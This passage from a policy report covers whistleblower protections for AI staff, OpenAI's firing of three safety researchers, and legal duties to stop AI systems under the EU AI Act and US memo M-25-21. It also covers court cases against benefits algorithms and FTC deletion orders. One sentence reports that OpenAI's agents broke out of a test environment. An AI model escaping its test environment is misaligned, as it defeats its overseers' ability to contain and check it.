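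The EU Whistleblower Directive protects staff only if they report a breach of EU law or reasonably believe there has been one. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the directive leaves national security largely to member states. An engineer in Dublin who objects to a lawful military contract may therefore have no breach of EU law to report.

Companies can also use contracts to keep former employees quiet. Breese reports that Liguori's campaign helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

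### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang managed safety programmes.

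OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't give specifics. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has good reason to guard such details, because its own agents have just broken out of a test environment.

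The three replied in an open letter to the company's safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each had a different story:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
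- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

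OpenAI has published neither its findings nor the rules it says the researchers broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. According to the letter itself, the company was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". That supports the researchers' claim of good faith, but it also means an honest manager could have thought they went too far. Wang's account is the hardest to reconcile with a dismissal. If it is complete, firing her was unreasonable, though OpenAI's reference to a pattern suggests the company thinks it is incomplete.

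As Bullock reads the law, it probably would not protect any of the three for sharing information with an outside safety group. California's law might help if OpenAI had punished them for raising a danger internally, but they would have to show that this was why they were punished, and the company denies it.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were justified. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe, so the cautious choice is to stop talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but that hasn't happened. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would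 work inside the company, each within an agreed scope, and that OpenAI could redact confidential information from what they publish.

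## When law requires or orders a system to stop

Whistleblower laws protect some of the people who report a harmful system, and other rules require organisations to stop it. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, and a White House memo does the same for US federal agencies. Courts and regulators can also order that a system be stopped in a particular case.

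### The EU AI Act

The act's stopping duties cover *high-risk* systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job or public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that a human overseer can ignore its output or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The system must then halt in a safe state, which can be hard to achieve. In the invented city, a provider could hardly call the halted state safe, because stopping the system would delay everyone's rent.

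Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. It doesn't have to prove harm first. If the invented city were in Europe, evidence that the score adds 20 points to claims with no previous address would probably trigger this duty.

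National *market surveillance authorities*, the regulators that check products on sale, can step in if neither company nor customer acts. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the act must order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline, normally no more than 15 working days away. If the operator does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country.

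Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July, days before they were due to apply, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty or power | Who has it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Let an overseer interrupt the system (Article 14) | Provider | No |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20) | Provider | No |
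| Suspend use on signs of danger (Article 26) | Deployer | No |
| Not sell or use a prohibited system (Article 5) | Provider and deployer | Yes |
| Order a correction, withdrawal or recall (Article 79) | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Yes, but only for breaches of rules already in force |

The three postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an authority has little to enforce against most of the systems people complain about. A ban on apps that make realistic nude pictures of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, so an authority can order the withdrawal of such an app. It can't yet use the high-risk rules to stop an unfair benefits score, although a data protection authority might be able to act under privacy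 law.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can impose daily penalties on a company that doesn't carry out its orders. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, which in practice favours repairing a system over withdrawing it.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and new copies of the unchanged system can still be sold. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption protects organisations that bought a system in good faith, but it also gives a private vendor a reason not to fix a faulty design, since a major repair would make the system subject to all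 the rules.

### When US agencies must switch off a system

M-25-21, a companion to the White House procurement memo M-25-22, requires agencies to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use doesn't comply with a list of minimum practices. OMB defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, and a way for people to appeal.

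The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud, forecasting crime and tracking vehicles in public. It exempts intelligence agencies, and its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A federal version of Arkansas's home-care algorithm, which sorted people by fixed rules, might therefore fall outside the memo.

An agency that doesn't want to stop has three lawful ways to continue without meeting every requirement:

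- It can decide that the use is not high-impact after all. If the memo presumes otherwise, an official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.
- It can run the use as a pilot, as long as the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. No one else can grant a waiver. The officer must renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

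Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in their latest inventories, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that few agencies had clearly stopped any uses when the deadline passed. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, and still had 90 high-impact uses running. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but didn't say how many.

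Other agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Some of these changes are probably right, since an office assistant is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. But the agency that makes the decision also benefits from it. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classifications (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

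Waivers have hardly mattered so far. FedScoop found one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a document search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can reclassify a tool or call it a pilot.

The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, moved a licence plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to the pilot stage. The agency gave no reason and deleted the entries about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Now that it is listed as a pilot, the tool no longer has to meet the minimum practices, though officers may be using it as before.

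The same agency retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate people with immigration cases from one to five on the risk that they would abscond. It also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that it had first used in January 2026. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* reminds agencies that high-impact hiring tools need either the minimum practices or a waiver, so the memo may have prompted the CV tool's retirement. The inventory doesn't explain either retirement, and the agency may instead have found the tools useless.

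In September 2026 Homeland Security adopted an internal policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's own bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that a rule with "its own off switch" is no rule. The policy requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still cover any waiver of the minimum practices. But a waiver of one of the department's own bans might never become public.

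M-25-21 has made agencies write down how they control risky systems, which is useful, and it may have ended a few of those systems. But the agency that wants to use a system also employs the officials who decide whether it must be stopped. The memo gives people harmed by a system no way to enforce the order to stop.

### Three governments in court

People harmed by a system can sometimes sue to stop it. Lawsuits ended a Dutch fraud-detection system and home-care algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas. Arkansas then faced another suit over the replacement.

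| | SyRI, Netherlands | Idaho | Arkansas, 2016 algorithm | Arkansas, 2019 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Right to private life | Due process: poor explanations and an arbitrary formula | Inadequate notice to a claimant (federal court) and to the public (state court) | Due process: cuts before appeals were decided |
| Time from lawsuit to outcome | About two years | About five years, to a settlement | Two years, to the state court's ban | Four years, to a settlement |
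| Cost to claimants | Unclear | Over $40,000 for experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time | About half the legal costs claimed in the federal case | Several months without home care |
| What came next | A broader law on data sharing | A duty to design a new method with the public | A simpler algorithmic system | The same programme with a better appeals process |
| Who paid | No damages | The state, by keeping care budgets up | The state, $83,787 in federal legal fees and costs | The state, $460,000 |

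#### SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch authorities combine records on work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag people for fraud investigations. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, so neither the judges nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy.

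The government didn't appeal the ruling. It had little to lose, since the newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud. The ruling also didn't forbid pooling data to detect fraud in general. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that lets public bodies and some private ones pool data to fight crime and fraud.

#### Idaho

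Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply in 2011, the state called the formula a trade secret, and participants sued in January 2012. The court made the state disclose the formula. Richard Eppink, their lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, later said the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it collected to build the formula because they were unreliable.

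In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula itself was arbitrary and so violated due process. This was a stronger result than in the other cases, because the state couldn't fix the problem just by publishing the formula or explaining it better. But proving that the formula was arbitrary took expert analysis and several years. The settlement, approved in 2017, protected participants' budgets until the state had a new method.

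#### Arkansas

Arkansas's 2016 algorithm cut care by 20 to 50 percent for about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the claimants. A federal lawsuit followed in May 2016, based on due process, Medicaid law and disability law (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS*, 2016).

One of the two claimants, Ethel Jacobs, was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease. Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported that a judge barred the state from reducing her care until it had properly explained why, and that she died 11 days later. That ruling protected her but did not ban the algorithm. Judge Griffen banned it in the separate state case because the state had not given proper public notice, so a government could comply with his ruling by adopting the same algorithm with proper notice.

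The state switched systems in 2019, after the legislature told it to drop the old one. The new system was simpler, but *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that the system classified 30 percent of participants as ineligible for any care. The state often stopped or cut people's care while their appeals were pending, although Legal Aid had warned it about this at least 18 times, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

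The $460,000 settlement came from this later case, not from the dispute over the 2016 algorithm. Three people sued state officials, who lost their claim to immunity on appeal in December 2022 and settled the following year. The state paid each claimant $120,000 and Legal Aid $100,000 for its costs (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023), and no vendor contributed.

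The state also agreed to keep benefits in place during a timely appeal, unless the person opts out. For about 11,000 people who depend on this care, that change may matter more than the money. But the published terms did not require the state to give up its assessment tool.

These cases suggest that courts can more easily stop a government from using a secret or unexplained system than a harsh one. Judges are used to deciding whether people received proper notice, but deciding how many hours of care someone needs looks like a policy choice. Claimants may therefore win on procedure and face a similar system a year later.

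### Bans and deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission can bring cases against companies for unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a harmed customer to sue. In most of its AI cases, the company has agreed to an order rather than fight in court.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint said the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or wrongly accused customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in largely Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

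In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to an order banning it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology, so the order mostly prevented it from starting again. The company closed its remaining shops in 2025, before the five years were up.

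Deletion is particularly useful when a company collected its data unlawfully. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had gathered information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms developed with it. A fine alone would have let the company keep what it had gained from the children's data. Deletion became more valuable to the Federal Trade Commission after a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the agency to recover money in many consumer cases.

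The agency can still seek both remedies but seems less willing to use them against AI companies. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of past orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the agency set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool to generate customer reviews. Hughes and Whitford reported that a commissioner described deletion as an extreme measure in 2026. The agency would probably still bring a case against a company that misused children's data, but it seems less likely to order the company to delete its model.

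### Whether vendors should share the bill

Rite Aid had bought its facial recognition from outside vendors. According to the complaint, one vendor stated in its contract that it made no promise about the accuracy of the matches. The agency acted only against Rite Aid, so the ban didn't stop a vendor from selling the same product to another chain.

The case for sharing liability is that the vendor often knows most about a product's flaws and can correct them for every customer at once. For example, in a lawsuit settled in 2024, rental applicants alleged that the tenant-screening score SafeRent sells to landlords discriminated against Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but a judge let the main housing discrimination claim go ahead. The company denied wrongdoing, paid about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders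 for five years unless an outside expert validated the score. Suing landlords one by one would have taken far longer to achieve the same result.

Vendors reply that they can't control how customers use a product, and often can't see how they use it. In the invented city, the vendor's fault raises a claim's score from 55 to 75, but the claim is on hold only because the city set its threshold at 70. With a threshold of 80, the same mistake would not have harmed this family. The Arkansas settlement also supports the vendors. It is a poor case to cite for making them pay, because officials had stopped people's care during their appeals, which a software company could not have prevented.

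The Verge reported in 2018 that a software vendor had mistakenly installed a version of the 2016 algorithm that didn't take diabetes into account. People lost hours of care because of the vendor's mistake, but the state was responsible for checking the system before cutting anyone's care.

European law is moving towards vendor liability, though only for some harms. Under a directive that covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software makers can be liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or data loss, even if nobody proves negligence. Late rent and discrimination don't count as damage under the directive. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

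A fair rule would divide the cost according to who could have prevented the harm. The vendor would pay for faults in its product and for changes it made without warning. The customer would pay for its own thresholds and for continuing to use the system after a warning. In the invented city, the vendor would owe compensation for claims held because of the blank-address fault until it reported the fault to the integrator and the city. If the city then kept using the score unchanged, it would owe compensation for claims held after that. This would give the vendor a reason to report the fault quickly and the city a reason to stop using the score.

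Such a rule could raise prices, and some vendors might refuse to sell to small agencies. Vendors might also ask to monitor their customers more closely, which would conflict with the privacy promises that kept Microsoft out of Unit 8200's files. They would have less reason to monitor customers if they were liable only for a product's own faults rather than for every use, because a vendor can test its own model without reading anyone's claims. Contracts would still need limits on disclaimers, since otherwise a vendor could shift all the liability back to a city that cannot test what it is buying.
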